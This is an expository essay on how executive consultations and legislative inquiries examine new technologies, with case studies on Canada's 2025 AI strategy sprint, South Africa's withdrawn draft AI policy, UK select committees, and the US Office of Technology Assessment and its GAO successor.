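# Fast executive consultation and slow legislative inquiry in the governance of new technology

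## Two ways of inquiring into a new technology

Governments often have to decide what to do about a technology they understand less well than its makers do. To narrow the gap, ministers and legislators invite written comments, question scientists and company executives, appoint panels of experts, and publish some account of what they heard. British and American governments did this with test-tube fertilisation and later with cloning, and governments around the world have been doing it with artificial intelligence (AI).

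Inquiry into a new technology takes two main forms. In an *executive consultation*, a government, minister, president or agency gathers outside views before the executive decides, often against a deadline of weeks. In a *legislative inquiry*, a parliament, a congress, one of their committees or a body that reports to them investigates a subject, usually taking evidence in public and often over a year or more. Who asks and how long they take are separate matters, and more time does not necessarily produce better answers, so the common view of consultations as quick and shallow and inquiries as slow and careful is true only of some.

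### What each process can and cannot do

The strength of an executive consultation is that the people who ask for advice also make the decisions. A minister can hear advice one day and publish a strategy, move money or instruct an agency the next. If a statute has granted *delegated power*, the authority to make or update detailed rules, the minister can also change binding rules, but cannot pass a statute alone. Participation is normally voluntary. When a US agency issues a *request for information*, a public notice inviting written comments on a question, a company can choose not to respond.

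Legislatures can summon people. In the British House of Commons, a select committee (a group of MPs from several parties, usually set up to watch one government department) may "send for persons, papers and records". In 2016, Hannah White listed some large exceptions to these powers for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. A committee cannot compel ministers, MPs or members of the House of Lords, so it can invite the prime minister but not order him to come. It also cannot compel anyone who is abroad. This is a problem for inquiries into AI, because firms with headquarters in the United States and China build most of the strongest models, as a Commons committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

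The summons also has little force. A witness who ignores one risks a finding of contempt, but the Commons last fined anybody for contempt in 1666 and last imprisoned anybody for it in 1880. Committees rely mostly on the embarrassment that refusing would cause. Rupert and James Murdoch agreed to testify about phone hacking at their newspapers only after a formal summons. This pressure failed with Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. He refused a committee's formal order, as the Hansard Society recounts in *Will they come when you do call for them*, and the House itself then ordered him to attend.

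A committee can make recommendations but cannot make law. The government responds to the recommendations, within two months in the case of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), and can reject them.

Either branch can also refer a question to an *advisory commission*, a temporary panel that reports and recommends but cannot decide. The Congressional Research Service, in *Congressional Commissions* (2026), counts more than 170 that the US Congress has created since 1989. A commission can give one subject the full-time attention that legislators cannot spare; the one on the attacks of 11 September 2001 had 80 full-time paid staff. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, the function of panels that advise the American executive should be "advisory only" (U.S. Code, 2010). Congress has come closest to delegating a decision on which military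 bases to close. Five times it had a commission draw up a list of closures and then considered the list under fast-track rules, which spared members the blame for a closure in their own district.

The branch of government a commission belongs to depends largely on who appoints its members. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Designing Congressional Commissions*, when a US statute doesn't specify the branch, a commission may be considered executive for some legal purposes if most of its members are presidential appointees, and legislative if most are congressional appointees.

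### Branch and speed

*Tempo* is the time from the event or order that starts a process to the publication of its findings. It varies independently of the branch of government that runs the process, and both the executive and the legislature have run fast and slow ones.

| | Fast: weeks to a few months | Slow: a year or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Executive** | Canada's AI sprint of October 2025, a 30-day consultation on a national AI strategy | The Warnock committee on human fertilisation and embryology, which British ministers appointed in 1982 and which reported in 1984 |
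| **Legislative** | *Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons committee report on AI safety, November 2026 | A study by the Office of Technology Assessment, an expert agency that served the US Congress from 1972 to 1995 |

The length of inquiries can vary widely within a single branch of government. One Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* 36 days after the first hearing of its inquiry. *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, in Computer Weekly, reports that another Commons committee began its inquiry into the governance of AI in October 2022. That inquiry took about 19 months, until May 2024. Congress has given some of its commissions less than six months to report and others three years or more.

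Executives can be slow too. A president may finish consulting in a month and then wait years for the rule. Gregory Dickinson, an American law professor, describes in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) how US rulemaking has *ossified*. An agency that wants a new rule must prepare cost-benefit and other analyses, pass internal and White House review, and draft every line with a future lawsuit in mind.

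The measured speed of an inquiry depends on the start date used. If Congress fixes a calendar date for a commission's report, the commission loses working time while leaders choose members and hire staff. If the deadline runs from the first meeting, the commission keeps that time, but the report may come out later. The 36 days of the Commons inquiry are counted from a hearing on 13 October 2026, but the report also cites testimony the committee took in April for separate work on AI and the workforce.

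### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Speed matters to these processes because of the *pacing problem*, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) treats this lag as a structural feature of legal institutions. A law can also outlive the technology its drafters had in mind. Dickinson's example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to target hackers who broke into sensitive government and financial systems. In 1996 Congress extended it to practically any machine on the internet. By the 2000s it could plausibly be read to cover an employee who checked private email at work against company policy. The Supreme Court did not narrow that reading until 2021, by six votes to three.

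Dickinson concludes that legislators should mostly stop trying to keep up with new technology. On the account he adopts, the pacing problem forces them to choose between "reckless action" without facts and "paralysis". He would rather leave new technology to old general law on fraud, negligence and contract, which judges adapt case by case. This works tolerably when somebody can see the harm, sue over it and receive compensation, but much less well when the harm is irreversible or spread thinly over everyone, because a court normally waits for a plaintiff.

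A government that could legislate overnight would solve the pacing problem but still face the *Collingridge dilemma*, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to change course, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Control becomes harder because firms, workers and customers have arranged their affairs around the technology and will defend it.

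Advocates of fast inquiry cite the half of the Collingridge dilemma that says a technology becomes harder to change over time, while advocates of slow inquiry cite the half that says too little is known about it early on. Neither half settles how long an inquiry should last, because the dilemma concerns when in a technology's life to act. A 30-day consultation in a technology's first year has little evidence to draw on, while one held ten years later would produce much better evidence about a technology that has become very hard to alter.

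Two further conditions decide whether a long inquiry is worth its time. One is whether new evidence will arrive during the inquiry. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were already in wide use when chemists discovered in the 1970s that they destroy the ozone layer, so an earlier panel would have had no known mechanism to investigate. The other is whether control will be lost in the meantime. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews decades of risk management, treats knowledge and control as separate variables, and finds that the tension between them is real but varies between technologies. When biologists first learned to splice DNA between organisms in the early 1970s, very little was known about the risks, and some experts feared that an escaped organism could cause a catastrophe. But most of the work depended on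 public money and a small community of researchers, so a moratorium held while experts assessed the risk, and the delay did little harm. The article places AI, cloning and nanotechnology among the technologies so loosely defined that both knowledge and control are poor, because the risks depend on countless particular uses and any rule is likely to cover too much or too little.

Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to favour decisions that are easy to reverse. Genus and Stirling think most people who cite the dilemma have neglected this part of his work. The methods they list include keeping several technical options open, preferring choices with low fixed costs, monitoring technologies after they are established, and treating public debate as a continuing process. If he was right, how often an inquiry reopens may matter more than how long it runs. Genus and Stirling also point out that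 he never explained how to identify the people a technology affects, or how those people would gain any influence over the outcome. Organisations with enough staff to answer every consultation could easily dominate a series of quick ones.

### Hamilton on haste

The idea that the two branches ought to move at different speeds is older than any of these technologies. In March 1788, in *The Federalist 70*, Alexander Hamilton defended the proposal to have one person head the American executive. He argued that good government needs energy, and that energy needs unity, because "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" come more readily to one person than to a group. He also argued that disagreement inside an executive weakens a measure at every stage and has no benefit.

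He took the opposite view of the legislature, where "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit". Party quarrels sometimes block good plans, but they also encourage deliberation and restrain a majority that wants to go too far. The delay has to come before the vote, because once a resolution passes it is law and resistance to it is punishable.

Hamilton was writing about making decisions, whereas an inquiry only finds things out. He opposed haste in a legislature because the laws it passes are binding. A select committee's report binds nobody, so a committee can publish in five weeks without the danger he described, provided that the bill that follows is properly debated. His praise of executive speed also applies only partly to inquiries. He was thinking mainly of carrying out measures, especially in war, where hesitation is dangerous, and a minister drafting a ten-year technology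 strategy is seldom in that position. He also counted secrecy among the executive's virtues, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to learn whose advice a minister took.

He also distrusted councils, partly because they slow a ruler down. That objection applies to a council with a veto, which the people a minister consults do not have. His other objection still applies to consultation. A ruler with a council can always say "I was overruled by my council", and the public cannot tell whom to blame. He thought such bodies were almost always "a cloak" for the ruler's faults.

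### Four tests, and the trouble with comparing

Four tests bring out the differences between these processes: the quality of the findings, capture, obsolescence, and influence on law.

Quality of findings means whether the facts were right at the time of writing, whether the reasoning supports the recommendations, and whether the authors were candid about what they did not know.

*Regulatory capture* occurs when regulation is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that one should expect it, since a few firms each have a great deal at stake while millions of consumers each have a little. Carvão and colleagues point out that it need not involve corruption. *Information capture* is a milder, related problem in which a group gains influence by supplying more information, or more technical information, than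 others can supply or officials can check. Genus and Stirling recall a case that troubled Collingridge. In the 1930s one man, Kehoe, was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings were used to set a safe exposure limit that was wrong.

Obsolescence concerns how soon events overtake an inquiry's findings. A slow inquiry may be out of date on the day it is published. A fast one is more current at first, but may rely so heavily on that month's news that it soon becomes just as outdated.

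Judging a process's influence on law means finding out what changed afterwards in statutes, rules or executive orders, and whether it would have changed anyway. A process can do well on one test and fail another. For example, officials can leave an accurate report unread but write a thin report's conclusions into law within months because those conclusions suit the people in power.

The tests are hard to apply because few cases are well documented, and those few concern different questions. Whether to permit research on human embryos is largely a moral question, on which two years of argument may bring people closer together. What an AI model can do is a factual question, and the answer may look different in two months. Simply comparing slow embryo inquiries with fast AI consultations would therefore confuse the effect of speed with the effect of subject.

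Politics complicates comparisons between fast and slow inquiries, because their speeds are not assigned at random. The Congressional Research Service reports the criticism that legislators create commissions for "blame avoidance," taking credit for addressing a controversy without taking a position on it and leaving the commission to take the blame if its recommendations prove unpopular. When Congress ignores such a commission, the commission's slowness may not be the reason. Quick consultations, by contrast, can look more influential than they were, because a minister who allows thirty days for comment may have already settled on the policy that follows. The most useful evidence therefore comes from the few cases in which a fast process and a slow one took up nearly the same question at nearly the same time.

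## How a rapid executive consultation runs

An executive consultation usually has seven steps. Something triggers it, and the minister or agency then sets a deadline, chooses advisers and writes the questions. Officials collect and summarise the answers, and the minister decides. A rapid consultation keeps all seven steps but shortens some. Canada's 30-day "national sprint" on AI strategy is unusually easy to follow step by step because Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the ministry that ran it, published its questions, the public's answers and its advisers' reports.

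### The trigger and the deadline

On 24 September 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence, told a conference in Montreal that "we need to update and move quickly". Canada, the first country to launch a national AI strategy, had last updated it in 2022. According to Global News' *Ottawa planning ‘refreshed’ AI strategy, minister says* (2025), Solomon promised a new one by the end of the year, "almost two years ahead of schedule". He needed no vote or statute to begin, and the public consultation opened a week later.

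A minister who can start a consultation so easily also chooses its timing, subject and tone. Solomon had already spoken of ending Canada's "over-indexing" on preventing harm, and critics of the consultation held the remark against him.

A thirty-day deadline suits organisations with staff to spare, but the Canadian legal scholar Teresa Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that civil society organisations, small businesses and people with full workloads find it much harder to meet. She thinks the timetable was unrealistic even for the government's appointed experts, because their reports did not appear until early February, although ISED may have held them back until its own summary was ready.

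On 6 November, six days after the consultation closed, a coalition of civil society groups, academics and advocates sent ministers an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025). They asked the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, make its panel of advisers more representative and rewrite the survey. They refused to take part until it did so.

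The government did not extend the deadline, and later dates give a rough idea of how much a three-month extension would have delayed the strategy. ISED published its summary on 2 February, 94 days after the consultation closed and the same date the signatories had proposed as the new deadline. On 31 March, 57 days later, Solomon said the strategy was "ready to go", as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *New AI strategy is ‘ready to go’ but delayed by world events*. At the same pace, a consultation that closed on 2 February would have led to a finished strategy in early July, about a month after the government published its strategy on 4 June.

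### The advisers and the questions

Solomon appointed a task force of 28 people and gave them the month of October to consult their networks and write recommendations. He launched it two days after his speech, whereas an open call for nominations would have taken weeks.

The member list in ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* supports the complaint that the panel leaned towards industry. Twelve of the 28 members worked for companies or investment firms. Two more led Build Canada and the Council of Canadian Innovators, which represent technology entrepreneurs, so half the panel came from business. The panel had one trade union researcher and nobody from a human rights or civil liberties organisation. Scassa recounts that the task force at first had no Black members, and that the government hurriedly added a law student after a large group of Black academics wrote to complain.

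Cohere, an AI developer in Toronto, was especially close to the process. It had signed an agreement with the government in August 2025 on the use of AI in the public service, and its chief AI officer was one of four task force members assigned to safety and public trust. Patrick Pichette, a partner in a venture capital firm that had invested in Cohere, advised the government to back national champions such as Cohere, according to BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*.

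ISED wrote 26 questions for the public under eight headings, including infrastructure, security and education. Fixed headings save time later, because officials know in advance where most answers belong, but they also set the agenda. Ten questions concerned AI adoption, commercialisation and the growth of Canadian firms, while three concerned safety and public trust. In one, ISED asked what support would make Canada's champions "own the podium". ISED did not ask about job losses, copyright or energy use, or whether the government should ban any uses of AI.

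The signatories of the open letter called this leading language with a predetermined framing. That is a fair description of the wording, but the questions were open-ended and many respondents ignored the premise. Asked how to scale up Canadian champions, many warned of an AI bubble. Others raised environmental damage and lost jobs unprompted. A slanted open question probably distorts answers less than a slanted multiple-choice one. It may do more harm by discouraging people from answering.

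### The intake

More than 11,300 people and organisations responded, the most in ISED's history. Each extra response to an online form costs the government almost nothing to receive, so a short consultation can still collect many responses.

Respondents chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of Canadians. They gave about 64,600 answers, an average of fewer than six each to 26 questions. Some 83% took part as individuals. Only 1,860 named the sector they worked in, and 35% of those chose IT, technology or cybersecurity. Among the 3,132 who gave their organisation's location, 7.6% were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of the country's population. Answers from such a group can supply ideas and arguments, but they cannot support Solomon's later claim that the strategy took the approach "Canadians told us they wanted".

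In December, opposition MP Maxime Blanchette-Joncas told Solomon that anonymous comments could let foreign actors influence the strategy (Global News, *Ottawa’s ‘refreshed’ AI strategy delayed to next year, minister says*, 2025).

The boycott also left a gap in the evidence. More than 150 individuals and organisations signed the open letter, and several of them later organised a "People's Consultation on AI", which accepted submissions until 15 March 2026, four and a half months after the official one closed. Some critics still took part in the official consultation. ISED received close to 300 supplementary papers and letters, and the non-governmental organisations among the senders asked for independent audits, public oversight and protection for marginalised groups. Scassa notes that ISED did not mention the controversy in its summary.

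### The summary

ISED had the most to gain from automation at this step, because sorting 64,600 free-text answers by hand takes a long time. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) describes the method. Survey software first picked out keywords, topics and sentiments. ISED also built what it called a classification pipeline from four large language models (AI systems trained to process and produce text), made by Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models cleaned up the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes.

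Human reviewers checked the work at several stages, and ISED reported a success rate of at least 90% in categorising responses. It also consulted outside research experts on the method. It used the same approach for the task force's 32 reports, and disclosed that parts of the summary copied or paraphrased the pipeline's output. ISED wrote that the result came "months faster than traditional methods".

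A 90% success rate could mean nearly 6,500 misfiled answers, and ISED did not explain what it counted as a success. That many errors would barely affect a theme that thousands of people raised, but they could hide one that a few dozen raised. Readers cannot tell common themes from rare ones, because ISED did not count how many respondents held each view. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* cites the claim that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, which does not indicate who they were or how many.

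Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, adds in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that ISED did not disclose its prompts or which passages the models had written. Attard-Frost also objects that three of the four models came from American companies, although ISED presented the exercise as "Canadian-centred".

Attard-Frost's most serious charge is that the summary turned political disagreement into "a false consensus". The task force's reports support this charge on regulation. Daniel Debow of Build Canada wanted light rules and no revival of the government's failed AI bill. Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, wanted an independent regulator and red lines that no use of AI could cross. ISED reported "widespread support" for ethical safeguards together with "streamlined regulatory frameworks", wording broad enough to cover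 both positions without describing either.

Scassa found a similar softening in ISED's account of the public's answers. Respondents had asked for strict regulation and penalties, but the conclusion described a "general consensus" about transparency, certification, audits and AI literacy, which she calls "a rather convenient consensus" for the government. She slightly overstates the softening, since the conclusion also mentions strict liability laws.

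Officials had little reason to use language models on the task force's reports. The reports totaled 348 pages, and a BetaKit reporter read all of them the week they came out. Officials could have done the same and described the disagreements accurately.

ISED deserves credit for publishing the raw answers and the individual reports at the same time as the summary. Because it did, Scassa's colleague Michael Geist could run the task force reports through two other language models and compare the results with ISED's. He argued that the government had not given the public "the full picture".

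### The decision

Solomon missed his own deadline by five months. In December he told a parliamentary committee that the strategy would come in the new year, but did not explain the delay. BetaKit attributed it to the need to process more than 11,000 submissions. In March Solomon blamed other issues and parliamentary business. By May he was instead saying that the industry "has changed dramatically" since the consultation and that he was still consulting labour leaders, environmentalists, young people and others (Global News, *Solomon says new federal AI strategy will analyze impact on jobs*, 2026). The Prime Minister launched the strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

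| Date | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | Solomon announces a new strategy | 0 |
| 1–31 October 2025 | Public consultation | 7–37 |
| 31 December 2025 | End of the year in which Solomon had promised the strategy | 98 |
| 2 February 2026 | ISED publishes its summary | 131 |
| 4 June 2026 | The government publishes the strategy | 253 |

The sprint therefore took 131 days if the summary counts as its findings, or 253 if the strategy does. The public could take part for 31 of those days. The stage open to outsiders was the most hurried, and most of the delay came after it. Still, if Solomon's account of the old schedule is right, the strategy came out more than a year earlier than planned.

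Many of the task force's ideas reappear in the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Michael Bowling, a computer scientist, had asked Canada to fund more AI research chairs, and the government promised to raise their number from 130 to nearly 200. Two members had proposed ambitious national projects, such as reducing hospital waiting times, and the government announced a programme of "AI missions", starting with $200 million for health. Michael Serbinis, a technology executive, had asked for investment funds totalling $9 billion and got one of $500 million.

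The government took up the public's requests for AI literacy, privacy law, clearer labelling of AI-generated content and a certification scheme for trustworthy products. It did not adopt the strict liability laws that respondents had proposed, or the opt-in consent and payment they wanted for artists whose work trains AI. It also left out Wells's independent regulator and red lines. The spending was also uneven, with $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models and studies their risks, and $700 million for subsidised computing power for smaller firms.

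These matches don't prove that the consultation changed anybody's mind. BetaKit observed that the findings in ISED's summary echoed what Solomon and the prime minister, Mark Carney, had already been advocating. In his September speech, Solomon had promised privacy reform and protection for children, both of which are in the strategy. The consultation more likely influenced the certification scheme, which respondents asked for and which was not among the promises reported from that speech. The strategy's emphasis on workers may have come as much from Solomon's unhurried meetings in the spring as from the sprint.

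Baxter (2026), in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*, called the resulting strategy a "high-level document" that was light on timelines and details. In July the Government of Canada (2026) had to seek some of those details through a separate consultation on AI transparency, which covered matters such as labelling AI-generated content and tracking serious incidents. It gave people a discussion paper and two months to respond, twice as long as the sprint.

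### A withdrawn draft in South Africa

Canada consulted before it had a draft. Governments often publish a draft for comment instead, which gives people something definite to criticise but also exposes careless drafting. South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March 2026, and the government published it on 10 April with two months for comments. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on 26 April. Its reference list contained fictitious sources, which he said had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the draft (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026).

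News24 had found that several of the academic journals cited in the draft did not exist, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious. Malatsi said the "most plausible explanation" was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026) also mentions feedback that AI had written whole sections, but Malatsi confirmed only the invented sources.

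South Africa's draft AI policy failed because nobody checked its references before publication. The comment period was not too short, since South Africans were to have twice as long as Canadians had. The idea was not new either, as a presidential commission had recommended a national AI policy in 2022. Opening the draft to the public did at least expose the mistake, and the draft was withdrawn 16 days after publication.

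*Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reported that in September Malatsi promised a new draft of South Africa's AI policy by March. A month later, an official said the public would not see it before March 2027 because the cabinet must first approve it for comment, according to *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026). Failing to check the reference list, which would have taken a few days, has set the consultation back by at least eleven months.

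## How a long legislative inquiry runs

A parliamentary committee goes through many of the same steps as a minister's consultation, but it does more of them in public and doesn't publish a strategy at the end. Select committees of the British House of Commons are a good example because they follow much the same routine whatever the subject.

### The steps of a select committee inquiry

The committee's members choose the subject. Ministers can neither block an inquiry nor write its questions, so MPs can look into subjects the government would rather avoid. Committee staff then publish a short list of questions and invite written evidence from anyone, usually for about a month. The committee publishes most submissions with their authors' names, so a company's rivals and critics can read and dispute its claims while the inquiry is still running. This was not possible during Canada's sprint,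 because ISED released the public's answers together with its summary.

Hearings come next. Witnesses usually appear in small panels, on camera, and staff publish a transcript. MPs can ask follow-up questions and put one witness's claim to the next, which an online form doesn't allow. The questioning is uneven, since few MPs are specialists and several of them may have to share an hour with three witnesses, but any evasive answers from executives or ministers are on the record.

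After the hearings the members discuss their main conclusions in private, and the staff write a draft in the chair's name. The members go through it paragraph by paragraph. Any of them can propose an amendment and force a vote, and the published minutes record how each member voted. Most committees try to avoid votes, because ministers find it harder to dismiss a report that MPs from their own party have agreed to. Seeking agreement can weaken a report, because deleting a disputed sentence is the easiest way to settle the argument.

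The government then has two months to reply. This deadline is a convention, with no penalty for missing it, but ministers who reject a recommendation are expected to explain why in public.

Collecting written evidence takes up little of a long inquiry. In the Commons' 19-month inquiry into the governance of AI, the call for evidence closed after about a month and the first hearing followed in January 2023. Further hearings, an interim report in August 2023 and the drafting of the final report filled the rest. A select committee usually meets about once a week while the House is sitting, stops for recesses and runs several inquiries at once, so a dozen two-hour hearings can take half a year to hold. Much of an inquiry's length is time spent waiting for the committee's next available meeting, which helps to explain how another Commons committee could finish *Guardrails for growth* in weeks.

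One benefit of the wait was that the MPs were able to discuss ChatGPT in the hearings. OpenAI released it in November 2022, the month the call for evidence closed, so few of the written submissions could have taken it into account.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

A select committee still learns about a technology mainly from witnesses, many of whom have money or careers at stake. The US Congress worried about this in the 1960s, when the executive had most of the expertise on large science programmes. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money", as Kunkle recounts in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995). Congress wanted its own experts, and in 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study the likely effects of new technologies.

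The original bill let the president appoint four of the board's members. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, persuaded the House to remove that provision, arguing that the president would in effect pick the director. The final Act gave control to six senators and six representatives, half from each party, so neither party could win a vote alone. The chairmanship alternated between the two chambers.

A study normally began when the chairman of a congressional committee requested it, either for himself or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*, the chairman and the senior minority member usually made the request together. Staff checked that they had the resources and that interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. The director then put a proposal to the board, which decided whether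 to go ahead.

For each major study, the staff recruited a separate advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome. The panel met two or three times, suggesting approaches early and criticising drafts later. Between meetings the staff ran surveys and workshops, visited sites, and hired contractors to analyse data or write case studies. Outside experts reviewed the draft, and the board reviewed the study before authorising its release. A full assessment took one to two years.

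Panel members did not have to agree with one another. The staff sought a wide range of views and took responsibility for the conclusions themselves. They gave Congress a set of options, with the arguments for and against each, rather than a recommendation. Jon Peha, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in the House Committee on Science's hearing record *Scientific and Technical Advice for the U.S. Congress* (2006) that many members do not want to be told how to vote, but want a trustworthy account of their choices to which they can apply their own values. The office also avoided the haggling over wording that a select committee goes through, because it could present a disagreement as two options.

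In return for this support, the office kept to questions that committees had asked, a limit set by its board. Emilio Daddario, the congressman who had championed the idea and became the first director, had hoped the office would spot harmful technologies early and warn Congress. According to Kunkle, the board approved the first study, on generic drugs, without waiting a month for the office's outside advisory council to meet. The second director drew up his own list of priorities and lasted barely a year.

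The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* puts the office's output at about 750 publications, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. When the office closed, about 200 people worked there. Two-thirds were researchers, and 58% of the researchers had doctorates. About 40% of the researchers were recruited temporarily for particular studies, so the office could change its expertise as its subjects changed. Its budget for fiscal year 1995 was $21.3 million, or about $33 million in 2019 prices.

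### Why Congress closed it

Republicans took control of the House in 1995 after four decades in the minority, and the office shut on 29 September that year. Its critics complained mainly of bias, cost and delay.

The complaint about bias dated from the mid-1980s, when the office published studies that cast doubt on President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against ballistic missiles, and concluded that it could not protect all Americans. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's independence and quality controls but accused some of its staff of setting out to discredit the project. The administration also accused the office of exposing defence secrets, a charge that Kunkle says did not hold up. Suspicion of bias persisted, and Frank Lucas, a Republican who was in Congress when the office closed, recalled in the House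 Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Experts Needed* (2020) that many in his party believed it had strayed from its nonpartisan purpose.

The complaint about cost was mostly that the Office of Technology Assessment duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, told the House that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, "can do the same thing". He also conceded that the office had "done a good job". Abolishing it saved a tiny amount by federal standards, but Peha points out that doing so had symbolic value. Republicans had promised for years to abolish government agencies, but large departments proved hard to close, and this was the only agency they eliminated.

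As an alternative to closure, Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving the office's work into the Congressional Research Service with 50 fewer jobs and a budget about a third smaller. Congress did not enact the plan. Senate appropriators opposed such a merger because they believed it would harm the research service. A wish to save money therefore cannot fully explain why the office was closed completely.

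Delay was a weakness. Peha says it was probably the most frequent criticism from both supporters and detractors, because some reports came out after Congress had made the decisions they were meant to inform. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House Committee on Science, made the same complaint in 2001. The committee's briefing paper for its 2006 hearing lists delay among the arguments people had made for closure.

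Complaints about delay are much harder to find in the record of 1995. The Congressional Research Service reprints extracts from the two chambers' committee reports and the floor debate. They concern duplication, cost and who else could do the work, and none mentions late reports. Somebody may have raised the point elsewhere in the debate, but the dated complaints about lateness that the service quotes come from 2001 and 2018.

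Two other facts suggest that delay was a secondary reason for closing the office. House appropriators named the National Academy of Sciences as one of the bodies that could take over its work, although the Academy's studies generally took 12 to 18 months, about as long as the office's own. Republicans had also raised their main objections before the office existed. In the 1972 debate, H. R. Gross of Iowa called it "one more boondoggling board" and asked why the General Accounting Office could not do the job. House Republicans split 76 to 79 over the bill. Delay probably lost the office some supporters who might have defended it, but its opponents had other reasons for wanting to close it.

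### The defenders' reply

During the 1995 debate, Daniel Inouye, a Democratic senator, disputed the charge that the Office of Technology Assessment duplicated the work of other agencies. He said that the General Accounting Office employed auditors and accountants, that the Congressional Research Service was busy answering members' requests, and that both were likely to face cuts too. Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican who voted to keep the office, argued that the public wanted Congress to do more with less, not "to do more knowing less".

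Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman, later defended the office against the charge of bias by saying that the missile shield plainly would not work as claimed, "so they said so". Peha thinks it hardly matters now whether the office was biased, because the appearance of bias is enough to destroy such a body. He suggested fixing its budget about four years ahead, so that anger over one report could fade before anyone could abolish the body.

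Defenders had a weaker answer on delay. They pointed out that staff briefed committees, testified and circulated shorter papers during long studies, so Congress did not have to wait two years to learn anything. Holt added that many of the reports were still useful in 2006. That is a good argument for thoroughness, but a report can stay useful for a decade and still arrive after the vote a committee requested it for. Peha proposed letting committees choose between a quick, narrow study and a slow, broad one.

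Even some of the office's supporters thought its loss mattered less than scientists claimed. Boehlert, who by 2006 was chairing the House Committee on Science, told the hearing that Congress had plenty of good advice and that its ignorance was often "a problem of not listening".

### The successor at the Government Accountability Office

The agencies meant to take over the work did little of it at first. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of the office, testified in 2019 that congressional requests to the National Academies doubled after the closure and fell back to their usual level a year later. In 2001 Congress gave the General Accounting Office up to $500,000 for a trial assessment. In March 2002 its staff began studying the use of biometrics, such as fingerprints, at US borders. They missed a June deadline and published their report in November. The agency, now the Government Accountability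 Office (GAO), completed only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020.

GAO's science and technology work grew after 2019, when it set up a dedicated team at Congress's urging. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) covers its output up to early 2025.

| | Office of Technology Assessment | GAO's science and technology team |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | About 200 at closure | 49 in 2019, a projected 175 in 2025 |
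| **Who starts a study** | Usually the chairman and senior minority member of a committee, with the board's approval | Committees, or often GAO itself |
| **Output** | About 750 publications of all lengths, 1972–1995 | 32 assessments, 53 two-page briefings and 67 audit reports since 2019 |
| **Time taken** | One to two years for a full assessment | A target of 12 months for an assessment, typically three months for a briefing |

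The 12-month figure comes from the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, compiled by EPTA, a European network of similar parliamentary bodies. GAO plans for 12 months, but its assessments may take longer. In 2024 the team issued six assessments, two of them on generative AI, which produces text and images. It has also begun to issue shorter assessments more quickly.

GAO has in effect adopted Peha's remedy by offering work at several speeds. A committee that cannot wait for an assessment can get a consultation, sometimes within 24 hours, and the team gave more than 90 of them in 2024. GAO's experts also advised one committee's staff continuously for six months before the committee voted on several AI bills. The Office of Technology Assessment had offered informal briefings too, but GAO offers quick advice as a separate service.

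Like the older office, GAO sets out policy options in its assessments. Blair, who had helped run the older office and admired it, told the 2019 hearing that GAO fell short of it. GAO used fewer outside experts, relied mostly on internal reviewers, and had not yet done an assessment at the request of both parties' committee leaders in both chambers. When leaders of both parties have asked for a study, neither party can easily dismiss it as the other side's project.

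Michael McCord, who served on a panel that reviewed Congress's scientific advice in 2019, said people may be reluctant to speak openly to GAO because its main job is to audit government programmes, and it could later use the conversation to criticise them. His panel recommended separating the technology team from the auditors as far as possible. GAO's chief scientist, Tim Persons, replied that the agency had taken on new kinds of work before and could do so again.

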